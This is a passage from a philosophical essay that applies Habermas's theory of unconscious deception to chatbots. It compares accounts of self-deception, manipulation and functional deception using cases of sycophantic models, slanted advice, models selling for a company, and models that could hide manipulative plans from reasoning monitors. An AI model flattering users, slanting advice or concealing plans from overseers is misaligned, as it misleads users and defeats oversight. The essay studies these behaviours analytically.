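As Fenoglio himself says, no experiment can refute the argument, since it concerns a position and not a capacity. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position. The drawback is that his criterion treats a model that conceals a plan exactly like one that repeats a slant from its training text. The criterion explains well why a model isn't a full partner in communicative action. But it rules out deception only if a deceiver must first have given his word, and some theories of deception don't require that.

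### Davidson, Mele and Trivers

Other theories ask less of the self-deceiver than Habermas's Freudian one, and a model might satisfy one of them.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson still required that the self-deceiver in some way believe the truth. In his 1985 essay "Deception and Division", a person has evidence that something is likely, and the thought of it moves him to make himself believe the opposite, perhaps only by turning his attention elsewhere. He then holds both beliefs, and in the strongest cases the unwelcome one sustains the welcome one. Because nobody could hold the two side by side, Davidson proposed a boundary between parts of the mind. He used the boundary to describe irrationality coherently and did not think a person could discover it by introspection.

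Paul fits Davidson's theory of self-deception if his doubts about the fund still help sustain his enthusiasm for it. A contradiction inside a chatbot would be much weaker evidence of self-deception. Its training text came from many writers who disagreed, so it may state under one prompt that the fund is expensive and under another that it is a bargain, without either claim suppressing the other. Researchers could in principle test for the causal link that the theory requires by weakening whatever in the model represents the fund's high charges. If the model has only a learned bias, its praise of the fund should grow, because an argument against the fund has gone. If the praise depends on a suppressed doubt, it should fade.

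Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, thinks that ordinary self-deception involves neither an intention to deceive oneself nor two contradictory beliefs. In *Self-Deception Unmasked*, from 2001, he gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person's motives bias the way he treats the relevant data.
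3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way.
4. The data he has at the time support the opposite belief better.

Mele draws on psychological research by James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman, according to which people who test a hypothesis try above all to avoid the errors that would cost them most. A simple formula conveys the idea. Let a be the cost of accepting a false claim and b the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting the claim is then the cheaper bet whenever its probability exceeds

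a / (a + b)

If wrongly trusting the fund costs Paul 1 and wrongly distrusting it costs him 4 in lost bonuses, he will accept that the fund is good whenever he thinks the probability is above 20%. An adviser who loses the same amount from either mistake would need a probability above 50%. Paul's lower threshold makes him quicker to trust the fund without his having to decide to fool himself.

Tuning can produce the same threshold. If the reward penalizes a needless correction four times as heavily as an undeserved agreement, the model maximizes its expected reward by agreeing with every user who has more than a 20% chance of being right. The model's agreement is often false, the bias produces it, and the prompt may contain better evidence for the other side. Three of Mele's four conditions therefore have a counterpart, provided a model's consistent statements can stand in for beliefs. The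 comparison is weakest on motive, because Paul bears the consequences of his own errors, whereas a low reward, as far as anyone knows, doesn't affect anything the model could care about. Mele's conditions also apply to beliefs on any subject, while Habermas requires self-deception about one's own purposes. A flattering model might count as self-deceived about the user's business plan without meeting that requirement.

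In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that where animals gain by deceiving one another, natural selection favours those that detect deceit. This in turn favours deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives, because they don't give themselves away. In a later paper with William von Hippel, he added that self-deception also spares the deceiver mental effort and leads to milder punishment if he is caught. On this theory, Paul's ignorance makes him a better salesman.

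A chatbot's false claim to be impartial could bring a similar benefit, since flattery works better on people who think the adviser is objective. But the benefit comes from the claim itself, so it can arise whether or not the model has any information to the contrary.

### Selection and training

Like natural selection, training preserves what has worked, without anyone having to foresee it. No one had to plan the first insect that looked like a twig or the first flattering answer. Developers also choose among finished versions of a model, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT-4o update partly because test users liked it. This is closer to natural selection than tuning is, because developers are choosing between whole variants.

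The comparison is weaker when it comes to who benefits. Natural selection spreads a trait because its bearers leave more descendants, so Trivers can say that self-deceivers' ignorance helps them reproduce. Tuning directly adjusts a single set of parameters to increase a reward that developers chose and can change, and any advantage goes to those developers or to the company that sells the model.

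Trivers's argument also depends on listeners who catch liars by signs such as nervousness. A chatbot's users can't detect such signs, so nothing would reward it for being unaware that it is deceiving them. A plan to mislead might show only in its written reasoning. If developers penalised every answer whose reasoning mentions an intention to mislead, tuning would favour models that mislead without writing the intention down, much as selection in Trivers's argument favours liars who show no signs of lying. Williams and colleagues found that safety training sometimes made manipulation subtler. The result could be a model that no longer plans to mislead, or one that plans to without writing it out. Only the first would have lost the knowledge that separates Ruth from Paul.

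### Strategic action without inner states

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) avoid the question of what a model knows by proposing the concept of "functional strategic action". A speaker acts this way when it adapts the form of what it says to the expected reception, as Habermas's strategic actor does, but it need not have intentions or be aware of doing so. They base the concept on an experiment in which four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. They ran 20 debates under each of five notices, which differed only in what they told the models about observers.

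The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. The table gives the average rise in this ratio from the first round to the last.

| Notice to the models | Rise in word variety | Average message (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers observe and evaluate you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
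| You are observed and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system evaluates you, no humans | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody observes you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your audience but do not monitor you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The notices made a significant difference overall (p = 0.031), but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the first and last rows differed significantly from each other. The experiment therefore did not establish a difference between models told they were observed and models told they weren't, or between human and automated observers, although the paper draws conclusions about both. The statistical evidence for an effect on length is much stronger, but the effect amounts to about 3%.

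Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that two independent runs of four of the conditions agreed almost perfectly. Three of the four pairs of averages match to a tenth of a percentage point (24.8% and 24.8%, for example), but the reported spread between debates would normally produce gaps of one or two points. The runs may therefore share data, or the figures may contain an error.

They also read the debates closely and found numbered lists and bold headings when the notice was that observers were present, and flowing prose when it was that there were none. The arguments were equally sophisticated in both conditions. Their most dramatic example, an excerpt from an unobserved debate, is 431 characters long, well below the average of 1,198 for messages in that condition.

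Even a clean result would be weak evidence of strategic action in Habermas's sense, because speakers adapt to their audience in communicative action too. A teacher, for example, uses simpler words with a child because she wants the child to understand. In this experiment the models talked only to one another, and nobody measured whether any of them achieved a goal.

The concept also does not favour manipulation over unconscious deception, because it leaves out what the speaker takes himself to be doing. It therefore does not distinguish Ruth from Paul. An open threat would fit the concept too, if the speaker tailored it to the listener. Distinguishing manipulation from unconscious deception in a model would require a functional substitute for knowledge, such as information about the aim that the model can use to plan its answers and can state when asked.

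Researchers could still use the design for a different measurement, by telling a biased chatbot that auditors will read its answers and seeing whether the slant itself shrinks. Ruth would probably tone down her advice if she knew that an inspector was listening, while Paul would carry on, since he thinks he has nothing to hide. A smaller slant would be only weak evidence of manipulation, because the model might have learned from its training text that documents for auditors are balanced and write accordingly, without any information about its own slant.

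### Manipulation without a manipulator's intention

Other writers start from a system's influence on people and ask how much of a mind that influence requires. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when a behaviour raises the reward a system receives in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's output through the user's state of mind to the reward. Such a path exists when the reward comes from users' thumbs-up ratings. A slant copied from sponsored articles involves no such path, so Carroll and colleagues insist on examining the training data as well as the reward.

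They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and stress that this makes no claim about a mind and doesn't excuse the designers. If a definition of manipulation left out intent, they point out, it would include a system that did something covert and harmful once while trying out actions at random. But including intent requires a way to measure it, and there is no agreed one. Ashton's criterion, modelled on criminal law, requires among other things that the system foresee that its action will cause the result. This is difficult to establish for language models because their picture of the world is implicit.

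Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, since someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. Judging harm requires knowing how the user's opinions would have developed without the system, and in politics people will disagree about which changes were harmful. A change in beliefs is not enough to show harm, since a system that picks mathematics exercises is also meant to change its pupils' beliefs.

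Law offers a way to assign an intention to an AI system without settling what the model itself intends. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), an article on the European Union's AI law, suggests that one can impute an intention from the designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intention or, as in negligence, the foreseeable effects. The article concedes that imputation becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designers. For the bank's chatbot, foreseeable effects would be the most promising basis, since nobody intended the slant.

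Carroll and colleagues mention Baron's looser standard for human manipulators, which requires an aim and recklessness about the means but no awareness of manipulating. Paul easily meets it. The philosopher Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, loosens the standard further by treating manipulation as indifference (he earlier called it "carelessness"). On his view, whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the aim of revealing reasons explains it. Someone who shares fake news to show which group he belongs to needn't want anyone to believe a falsehood, but he doesn't choose what to share in order to give people reasons. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post that draws on Klenk's work, extends this to recommender systems and generative AI, where what the system optimises for takes the place of an aim. The influence must not be accidental, but nobody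 has to intend it.

Klenk's account counts Ruth and Paul as manipulators, but not Ines, who had the wrong table of charges. It therefore counts the flattering chatbot as manipulative without any speculation about self-deception. But the account may be too broad. Pretraining optimises for matching text, so the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain any of a purely pretrained model's answers, including the correct ones.

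In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They call it "hard" when the speaker intends to mislead the hearer about the speaker's agenda and "soft" when there is no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Indifference to truth explains why a model might make something up, but it doesn't by itself explain why the errors would keep favouring the bank. The description also fits less well when developers reward models for correct answers.

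Biologists and philosophers of biology speak of deception even where there is no intention to deceive. Some orchids resemble female wasps, and the males that try to mate with them carry off their pollen. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, hold that a state is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation, whether or not the deceiver benefits directly. The philosopher Krstić puts it more briefly, saying that a state is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the idea to people. If the function of someone's behaviour was to mislead, the other person's error was no accident, even if there was no intention behind the behaviour. On this view, Paul deceives his client, and Fenoglio's point that a model vouches for nothing doesn't rule out deception by a model, because an orchid vouches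 for nothing either.

If training can give a behaviour a function, as selection does, the answer depends on whether the behaviour was rewarded because it misled people. If a chatbot reports a booking it never made and the user gives it a thumbs-up only because she believes the report, the function of the behaviour is to mislead her. Flattery is a mixed case, since some raters reward it because they falsely believe it and others because they like the supportive tone. The slant from sponsored articles survived training because it helped predict text, so its effect on clients is a by-product.

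The functional theory is still disputed. Critics object that such theories, particularly Brian Skyrms's, class some fully cooperative exchanges as deceptive. *Deception as Mimicry* answers other objections, by Birch and by Fallis and Lewis. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) extends the approach to people who mislead themselves through behaviour whose function is to mislead. A model's claim to be impartial could acquire the function of misleading users if raters rewarded the claim because it misleads. To count as functional self-deception, the claim would have to mislead the model itself, and no reward that developers are known to use depends on whether it does.

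### Four cases

The most useful disagreements between the accounts are about concrete cases. In the first, a chatbot flatters its users because tuning amplified the raters' preference for agreement. In the second, a writing assistant's suggestions lean to one political side because its training text did. In the third, a model's written reasoning sets out a plan to exploit the user, and the plan guides the answer. Without that last assumption, the plan might be just more text.

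The fourth is a model whose company has told it to sell. Giannouris and colleagues note that such a model could pursue the company's aim openly, by recommending the product while presenting the evidence fairly. In Habermas's terms, that would be open strategic action if the customer knew she was dealing with a seller. The models they tested instead slanted the wording of their summaries, by between 0.15 and 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. A customer who sees only the summary has no neutral version to compare it with.

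| Description | Unprompted flattery | Slanted writing assistant | Reasoning that states a plan | Told to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (Habermas) | No knowledge shown | No | Closest match | The company, if it expects misleading summaries; the model by analogy |
| Systematically distorted communication (Habermas) | By analogy, if something keeps the truth out | No aim to hide | No, the plan is explicit | No, the instructions state the aim |
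| Self-deception, Davidson | No doubt shown to sustain the praise | No | No | No |
| Self-deception, Mele | By analogy, with reward in place of motive | Bias without a motive | No | No false belief shown |
| Self-deception, Trivers | Possible if raters also reward claims of impartiality | No | No | No |
| Functional strategic action | Yes | Only if the slant varies with the reader | Yes | Yes |
| Carroll and colleagues' four axes | Incentive and covertness; intent unclear; harm varies | Covertness; harm disputed | Intent; covertness if the user can't see the reasoning; harm likely | Intent plausible; covertness if the user can't see the instructions; harm varies |
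| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes, on a strict reading | Yes | Yes, for the wording |
| Functional deception (Artiga and Paternotte) | Where the reward depended on a false belief | No, a by-product | Yes, if the plan is to mislead | Probably, for the wording |
| Indifference to truth (Hicks and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not if the plan depends on what is true | Poor fit, since the facts are accurate |

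## Could someone other than the model be the self-deceived party?

Habermas's 1982 definition requires only one participant to be self-deceived. An exchange between a client and the bank's chatbot could therefore be systematically distorted if some person has an aim they hide from themselves, even if the chatbot has none. The model would then pass on a distortion that comes from people. Gross allows that both sides of a conversation may be self-deceived, and thinks this was the more common case in Nazi Germany.

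The self-deceived party could be a user who asks for advice, a rater whose choices shaped the tuning, a developer who offers the product or a writer of the training text. Like Paul, that person would have to want a result while sincerely claiming to seek an understanding, and so be wrong about their own aim and not only about the fund. They must also take part in the exchange, which is obvious for the user but doubtful for a rater who compared two answers months earlier.

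### Users

Suppose the client has half decided to buy the fund, but her sister objects. The client asks the chatbot for an independent opinion, and it agrees with her. If she wanted to know whether the fund was good, she got bad advice. But she may have wanted something to use against her sister while telling herself she wanted advice. In that case she meets Habermas's conditions for the self-deceived party, and the chatbot's role is like that of a friend who agrees with everyone.

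Participants in the flattery experiments preferred approving replies. They may have wanted approval without admitting it, or they may have wanted good advice and misjudged what they got. Researchers could correct that mistake by telling users that a chatbot sides with nearly everyone, then offer them a franker one and see which they choose for their next quarrel. A user who says she wants frankness but keeps finding reasons to return to the flattering one is behaving like Paul.

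A user who deceives only herself does not yet distort communication with anyone. Her communication with her sister would be distorted if she says she wants to settle their argument but actually wants to win it. In the flattery experiments, some of the messages that participants wrote without an apology may have been distorted in this way, with the chatbot as a cause of the distortion but not a party to it. We cannot tell how many from a count of apologies.

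### Raters

A rater who chooses one answer over another tells the developer that it is better. The rater would be self-deceived if he were rewarding comfort or confirmation while believing that he was judging quality. A rater who picks the answer that agrees with the user because he shares the user's false belief is not self-deceived. He is more like Ines, who judged honestly from an outdated table of charges.

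Studies of rating data show that raters lean towards agreement, but not what the raters thought they were doing. The lean may also be too small for them to notice. Suppose a rater sees pairs of equally good answers and picks the agreeing one 55% of the time. Over 100 pairs he would pick it about 55 times, but a rater with no preference would pick it 55 or more times about 18% of the time by luck. He would have to rate about 400 pairs before his expected count, 220, was two standard deviations above the 200 expected from a rater with no preference. He can therefore be unaware of his preference without having suppressed any doubt.

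Developers could look for self-deception by asking raters how much agreement influences them and how much it influences other raters, as the survey of doctors in training asked about gifts. They could then show each rater their record over thousands of choices. A rater who accepted the evidence would only have been mistaken, while one who found a new justification for every pattern in it would be closer to Paul.

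### Developers

Developers speak to users through product descriptions, public notices and the assurances they train a chatbot to give. They would be self-deceived if they pursued usage or sales while sincerely believing they were offering impartial help. A company has no single mind, so the claim has to be about particular people within it, and some of them may see the situation more clearly than others.

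OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update is the best available evidence, but it is ambiguous. Staff who had come to equate being liked with being helpful might let test users' approval outweigh expert testers' unease without noticing. But no evaluation had shown them that the update was sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within days. Ines would have done the same once she saw the current table, while Paul would have defended the update. The withdrawal is only moderate evidence of an honest mistake, because the public backlash gave the company a reason to act quickly whatever its staff believed.

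A developer who now knows that users' ratings can reward flattery is less likely to be making an innocent mistake if he keeps training on those ratings. If he does so because flattery retains users, while advertising impartial help, he is using the model to manipulate them. If he instead sincerely explains away each complaint, his case fits what Habermas calls unconscious deception.

A developer may also call a product neutral because he shares the slant of its answers and so doesn't notice it. His mistake would come from the same culture as the training text.

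### Writers and their culture

A culture cannot deceive itself the way Paul can, so this version of the argument must be about the people who wrote the texts and those who read them. They would have to hold convictions that misrepresent their own situation, and training would have to carry those convictions into the model's answers. If the client shared those convictions, the model would be relaying the words of self-deceived people to another self-deceived person.

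Researchers have mostly studied whether models express some people's opinions more than others'. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and the models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including people aged 65 and over. The models tested are now obsolete, and few users ask chatbots to answer poll questions.

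*IssueBench* (2025) measures opinions in a more ordinary setting, requests for help with writing. It draws 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates from records of real conversations. It frames each issue in three ways and combines every version with every template, then tests eight models on the resulting 2,490,576 prompts. It defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue, so a slant must recur across differently worded requests to count.

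That consistency cannot be taken for granted. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026), Paolo Monti, a philosopher who applies Habermas to chatbots, surveys research on the values that models express. He reports that the link between a model's training languages and the cultural values in its output appears erratic and varies with context. Further training shifts those values, but the content of the training data does not seem to be the main reason. Some researchers therefore describe a model as a superposition of many cultural perspectives, with the prompt affecting which one appears. If so, a model may carry fragments of many people's convictions rather than one culture's outlook.

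The results on slanted summaries suggest that models also pick up habits from particular kinds of writing. Giannouris and colleagues found the most distortion in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, where the institution's aim resembled familiar forms of persuasion, such as winning support for a reorganisation. They suggest that legal scenarios prompt a more cautious style. If this explanation is right, the models reproduce the way institutions usually write when they want to persuade, and the people who wrote that way may have slanted their writing knowingly.

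### When a skew is ideological

A skew in a model's opinions does not establish that anyone's convictions were ideological. In a chapter of *The Idea of a Critical Theory*, reprinted in Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguishes a neutral sense of "ideology", in which every human group has one, from three critical senses. In the critical senses, beliefs can be ideological because of faults in their content or in the grounds for holding them, because of what they do, or because of where they came from. In Eagleton's summary, they may be untrue, they may be true but help to maintain an unjust power, or they may spring from a discreditable motive that their holders are unaware of.

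The table applies these senses to four habits a model might have. The spelling example is invented, and the others come from cases discussed earlier.

| Habit | False content? | Tainted origin? | Upholds unjust power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American spelling, because most of the text used it | No | No | No |
| Praise for the bank's fund, from paid articles | Yes, but an ordinary factual error | Yes, a sales motive hidden from readers | It serves the bank, which may not be unjust |
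| Agreement with whatever the user believes | Only when the user is wrong | Perhaps, if raters reward confirmation unknowingly | Not consistently |
| Contempt for speakers of African American English | Yes | Yes, a history of racism | Yes, if it influences decisions about jobs or sentences |

The spelling is a harmless statistical skew, and the dialect prejudice is ideological in all three senses. The fund is harder to classify. Geuss says that in most of the interesting cases an ideological delusion is not an empirical error, even a sophisticated one. In one of his examples of a fault in content, a set of beliefs depends on a mistake about what kind of belief some of them are. Someone who thinks women naturally make better secretaries, for instance, mistakes a social arrangement for a fact of nature. Someone who believes an expensive fund is cheap isn't confused in this way, and a table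 of charges can correct the belief.

*Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) gives a stricter account of the functional sense. According to functionalist views, ideologies exist because they support unjust social orders. A prejudice in society could exist for that reason, but a language model acquires the same prejudice because it helps predict text, whether or not it supports such an order. The functional explanation then applies to the people whose prejudice the model copied, not to the model's copy.

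Only one of Geuss's senses of ideology, the one about origin, directly involves hidden motives. Someone may repeat a belief that supports an unjust order simply because everyone around him does, with no motive to conceal. Evidence that a model's slant favours the powerful is therefore not enough to establish self-deception, even among the writers. Habermas's own concept of ideology is narrower, since it involves self-deception.

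Researchers also need a standard for judging a belief false. Buchanan and Levinson ask how critics can be sure that their own society's ideology has not distorted their judgement. Comparing a model with opinion polls avoids this difficulty, but a model that perfectly matched a prejudiced public would then appear unbiased. *IssueBench* accepts that a consistent stance is desirable on some issues, but someone with opinions of their own still has to decide which ones.

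### Monti's two applications of Habermas

Monti's work is the closest existing application of Habermas to chatbots, although he does not describe them in terms of self-deception. Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, asks what moral status language models have when they contribute to public debate. He regards them as authors, since they produce original text that can clarify a discussion, but not as communicative agents. Each of Habermas's validity claims presupposes a relation that a model lacks:

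- A claim to truth presupposes experience of the world, so a model's truth claims derive from those in its training text.
- A claim to rightness presupposes social relations between people who share a way of life.
- A claim to truthfulness must be borne out by the speaker's conduct, and a model has neither inner states to express nor conduct beyond its writing.

Monti allows that models might soon interact with the real world in other ways, but doubts that this would amount to a shared life.

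Monti finds a precedent in Habermas's remarks on animals, which take part in human interactions without bearing responsibility for them, so the responsibility falls on people. For text from a model, he divides it among company owners, developers, users and those who share the text. He rejects a simple transfer of responsibility, because a developer has not said what the chatbot says. But people who bring the text into a discussion can act as what he calls "moral proxies", and they should disclose where it came from and be ready to defend its claims.

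This supports the idea of a model as a carrier, because the claims come from people and need people to stand behind them. But a person can be responsible for a claim without deceiving himself, as a careful adviser may be when text has misled him. If Paul reads the chatbot's recommendation aloud to a client, he takes on the claim to truthfulness himself, and we can then ask whether he is deceiving himself. The chatbot may help him deceive himself by giving him a respectable reason for the sale that appears to come from outside the bank.

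In his 2026 article, Monti considers how chatbots affect their users. He calls chatbots "linguistic machines" because they perform like speakers without being partners in the search for understanding. Habermas holds that people interpret their needs through shared cultural values, and that others must be able to criticise the terms in which someone sees his own interests. A chatbot can suggest new terms, but according to Monti it cannot reflect on its own values in return. He adds the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that people depend on their community's language to judge their own desires as admirable or contemptible. If chatbots supply much of that language, they could narrow what people are able to want or to say against prevailing opinion.

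For example, the client might begin by saying that she wants to stop lying awake over money. The chatbot translates this into "long-term goals" and "risk appetite", phrases common in investment sales, and she later uses them to describe her needs to her sister. Unlike Clara, who lost the words for her anger, the client would have replaced hers with more fluent ones, without any inner conflict. She might end up mistaken about what she wants, which is closer to Habermas's idea of self-deception than a mistake about fees would be. But she would still not be pursuing a hidden result, so even this case does not fully meet his definition.

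Monti calls the danger "value capture", a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. It happens when someone whose values are rich or still forming enters a setting that offers a ready-made expression of some value, and that expression comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted. Monti thinks companies and governments could do this to public language through chatbots, without having to simplify the values as much as institutions usually do. He considers this a form of domination, which Philip Pettit defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices.

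The argument is plausible, but Monti offers no measurements of users' vocabulary or self-understanding. It is also hard to reconcile with his own evidence that the values models express are erratic. A chatbot that offers different terms in every conversation does not push its users in one direction or give them a single expression that could take over their reasoning. Monti answers that companies and skilled users can control which perspective a model adopts. If they do so deliberately, Habermas would say they are manipulating users. The deception would be unconscious only if they believed they were merely helping users to express themselves.

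### A carrier is not a party

One can object to treating a model as a carrier of distortion because the self-deception may belong to other people. If the people who wrote the text or rated the answers deceived themselves, and the client believed the result, then the model is just the latest means of passing on the distortion. Similarly, a newspaper that prints a sincere bigot's column is not self-deceived, and explaining the bigotry doesn't require a theory of newspapers. The question is also old, since Oka applied the concept of distorted communication to the mass media in 1983. *Toward a critique of systematically distorting communication technology* argues that Habermas never adequately explained how private interests take over public space through technological media.

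The objection is right about who is deceived. Everything that makes the dialect prejudice ideological could also be true of a pamphlet with the same content. Raters and writers are also hard to count as participants, because they never address the client and may not know she exists. They are participants only if the whole chain from their choices to her screen counts as a single exchange. Habermas judges exchanges as wholes, but he had in mind people who could question one another.

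Some theorists would reply that the model is a party. According to Fenoglio, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann regarded communication as a social system that is distinct from consciousness and is complete once the receiver understands. Whether a participant is conscious is then secondary. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo likewise propose treating models as communicative actors without crediting them with consciousness or intentions. Crosato (2024), in *Discourse Ethics to the Test of ICTs*, reports a more cautious argument by Paolo Capriati. Habermas's discourse ethics requires participants to understand and to have interests, and Capriati asks whether machines do. He hypothesises that they can enter a communicative exchange, though not a linguistic one in the strict sense. None of this makes the model self-deceived. Luhmann's approach makes it easier to count a model as a participant because it sets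 aside what participants think they are doing, and that is the only difference between Ruth and Paul.

Even if a model only carries other people's distortions, tuning can amplify them, whereas a pamphlet just prints what someone wrote. Raters' preference for agreement explains the direction of a flattering model's bias, but the bias may be stronger than any rater's preference.

A model can also answer questions about itself. A client who suspects a pamphlet has to ask the publisher who paid for it, but she can ask a chatbot directly, and it may assure her that nobody paid for its advice. That assurance is a new sentence that perhaps no writer or rater ever considered, so there may be no person who is lying or self-deceived in giving it.

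## What remedy does Habermas prescribe for unconscious deception?

A client who suspects that Ruth is deceiving him has some hope of exposing her. She knows the other fund is better, so she may have said so to a colleague or bought it for her own mother. Habermas held that speakers cannot prove their sincerity by argument and can only show it through their actions, so insincerity comes to light when words and actions don't match. Ruth has no honest answer to such evidence, and the bank or a court can hold her to account.

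Paul would sincerely deny the same charge. If the client showed him that he had recommended the bank's fund to forty people in a row, he would say that it happened to suit all of them. Punishing him as a liar would be unjust and would not change how he sees the fund.

Habermas normally expects people to repair a failed understanding by arguing. In her introduction to his essay collection *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998), Maeve Cooke explains that when people no longer take each other's claims for granted, they can turn to strategic action, break off the conversation or start to argue. Anyone who argues seriously has to suppose, among other things, that all sides want to reach agreement, that only the better argument has any force, and that nobody has knowingly suppressed a relevant one. Paul does not violate the last supposition, because he suppresses the case for the cheaper fund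 without knowing it. He would argue in good faith and still not change his opinion.

In 1981 Habermas described a form of argument for dealing with self-deception, which he called therapeutic critique. He reserves the word "discourse" for arguments in which the participants must suppose that no external or internal pressure limits what they can say. When they cannot suppose this, he calls the argument "critique". He thinks that people who systematically deceive themselves behave irrationally, but that they can still show a special kind of rationality by letting others enlighten them. His model is the conversation between a psychoanalyst and a patient.

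### From symptom to recognition

Habermas had developed the model in *Knowledge and Human Interests*. Clara, who says she is "tired" when she is angry, could be the patient in that model.

Clara goes to an analyst because she is unhappy. She sleeps through whole weekends, and she and her husband hardly talk. Her suffering gives her a reason to put up with the analysis. Habermas, following Freud, adds a moral condition. She must be willing to regard her tiredness as part of herself rather than as something that has merely happened to her, like flu.

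The patient says whatever comes into her head. In the third month the analyst moves an appointment without asking her, and she arrives too tired to talk. She is repeating with the analyst what she does at home and once did with her father. Freud called this transference, the patient's projection of childhood fears and wishes onto the analyst. The analyst can then propose an account of the hidden motive that traces her tiredness to her fear of her father.

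A proposal like this usually fails at first. Clara may call it far-fetched, or agree politely and forget it by the following week. In a passage that Gross quotes, Freud says the analyst must give the patient time to get to know this resistance and work through it. He says this may be arduous for the patient and "a trial of patience for the analyst", but he thinks it brings about the greatest changes and distinguishes analysis from treatment by suggestion.

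The analyst's account succeeds when Clara can tell it herself. She remembers an afternoon that the analyst knew nothing about and corrects a detail, and one evening she tells her husband that she is angry. Habermas thinks the compulsion weakens at this point, because it depended on her being unable to say what moved her. He uses Hegel's phrase "causality of fate" for such compulsions and contrasts it with the causality of nature. A surgeon who knows why bones break can use the law but can't abolish it, whereas Clara's insight, according to Habermas, dissolves the connection between her anger and her tiredness. The interpretation therefore works only if she accepts it and applies it to her own life, whereas a splint works even if the patient rejects the surgeon's theory of fractures.

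Habermas says that analyst and patient are not equals during the treatment, as two sides in a debate would be, and that the conditions for a real debate hold only after the therapy has succeeded. Gross plays down the inequality. He thinks analysts have no superior kind of reason and work with whatever reason the patient still has, so the two need to agree on little more than the law of contradiction. Clara can see, for instance, that she can't both have no objection to her husband's decision and slam a door because of it.

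But the law of contradiction tells Clara only that something in her story is wrong, not that the trouble goes back to her father.

### The patient's assent

If Clara's acceptance is the test of the analyst's account, a persuasive analyst could pass it with a false theory. The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum made this objection in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), which begins with a long attack on Habermas. He denied that patients have a privileged view of the causes of their own behaviour. He drew partly on experiments collected by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people gave confident but wrong explanations of their choices. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. On Grünbaum's view, when Clara says "yes, that's it", she may just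 be applying a theory her analyst taught her.

To illustrate the objection, suppose an interpretation has an even chance of being right, and that patients eventually accept 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Clara's acceptance then raises the probability that hers is right from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If analysts are equally persuasive whether they are right or wrong, her acceptance is no evidence.

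Habermas had anticipated part of this objection. Like Freud, he held that a patient's yes or no does not by itself settle whether an interpretation is correct, because she may agree out of compliance or disagree out of resistance. He looked instead at whether she resumes the development that her illness interrupted, for example by recovering new memories and behaving differently. Grünbaum extended the objection to recovery. Freud had once argued that patients overcome their conflicts only if the interpretations match what is real in them. If that were true, one lasting cure would prove the analyst right. But some patients recover without treatment or in therapies based on rival theories. Like assent, recovery is evidence only to the extent that it happens more often after correct interpretations than after wrong ones.

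Grünbaum also rejected the idea that insight dissolves a causal connection. If a repressed wish causes a symptom, the symptom should go away when the repression does, just as a fire goes out when it runs out of oxygen, which confirms the law of combustion. Grünbaum is right, and Clara's recovery would likewise be an instance of a causal law. Habermas can still make the weaker claim that in this kind of case the patient's understanding is part of the treatment.

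Clara's assent still matters because accepting the account is part of what Habermas means by emancipation. If a drug ended her tiredness, she would be better off but would know no more about herself, so she would still be deceiving herself. But her acceptance is poor evidence that the account is true. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, as it did in the case of the doctors who took free trips, where it came from their prescriptions.

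### Who may treat a society?

Habermas wanted to develop a theory of psychoanalysis and also to show how a society could free itself from ideology. Critics soon asked who would take the analyst's role for a whole society.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, known for his theory of interpretation, raised this problem in a debate with Habermas that began in 1967. A psychoanalyst has authority over a patient because the patient has come for help, and the rules of the profession limit that authority. In ordinary life, someone who treats every remark as a symptom is a spoilsport whom others learn to avoid. Social critics want to cure the illusions of people who have not asked for their help, and their opponents can diagnose them in turn. Each side can then explain the other's disagreement as resistance instead of listening to it. Gadamer also doubted that critics could step far enough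 outside the traditions that formed them to judge those traditions.

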